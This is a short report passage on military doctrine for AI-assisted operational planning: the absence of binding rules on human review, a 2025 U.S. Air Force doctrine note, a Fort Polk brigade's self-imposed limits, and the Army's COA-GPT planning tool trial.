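No armed force appears to have published binding doctrine that reserves specific planning decisions for people, requires AI planners to show alternatives, or requires tests of whether reviewers catch mistakes. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. The U.S. Air Force has come closest to official guidance with a 2025 doctrine note on AI. Its *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* presents the note as a reference for operational and strategic planning. According to ExecutiveGov (2025), the note discusses human judgment in high-risk situations and warns that AI lacks sensitivity to context. Annett and Giordano wrote in May that there was still no clear standard for how much human involvement is enough.

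The Fort Polk brigade followed its limits in practice, and its captains urge other units to write such limits into their standing procedures before a war. They expect the Army's planning manual to need a chapter on AI eventually. Meanwhile, the Army is working to automate the step the brigade kept for people. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, its researchers took an experimental program called COA-GPT (COA stands for "course of action") to a large exercise in California in July. They hope it will cut planning from days or hours to seconds.
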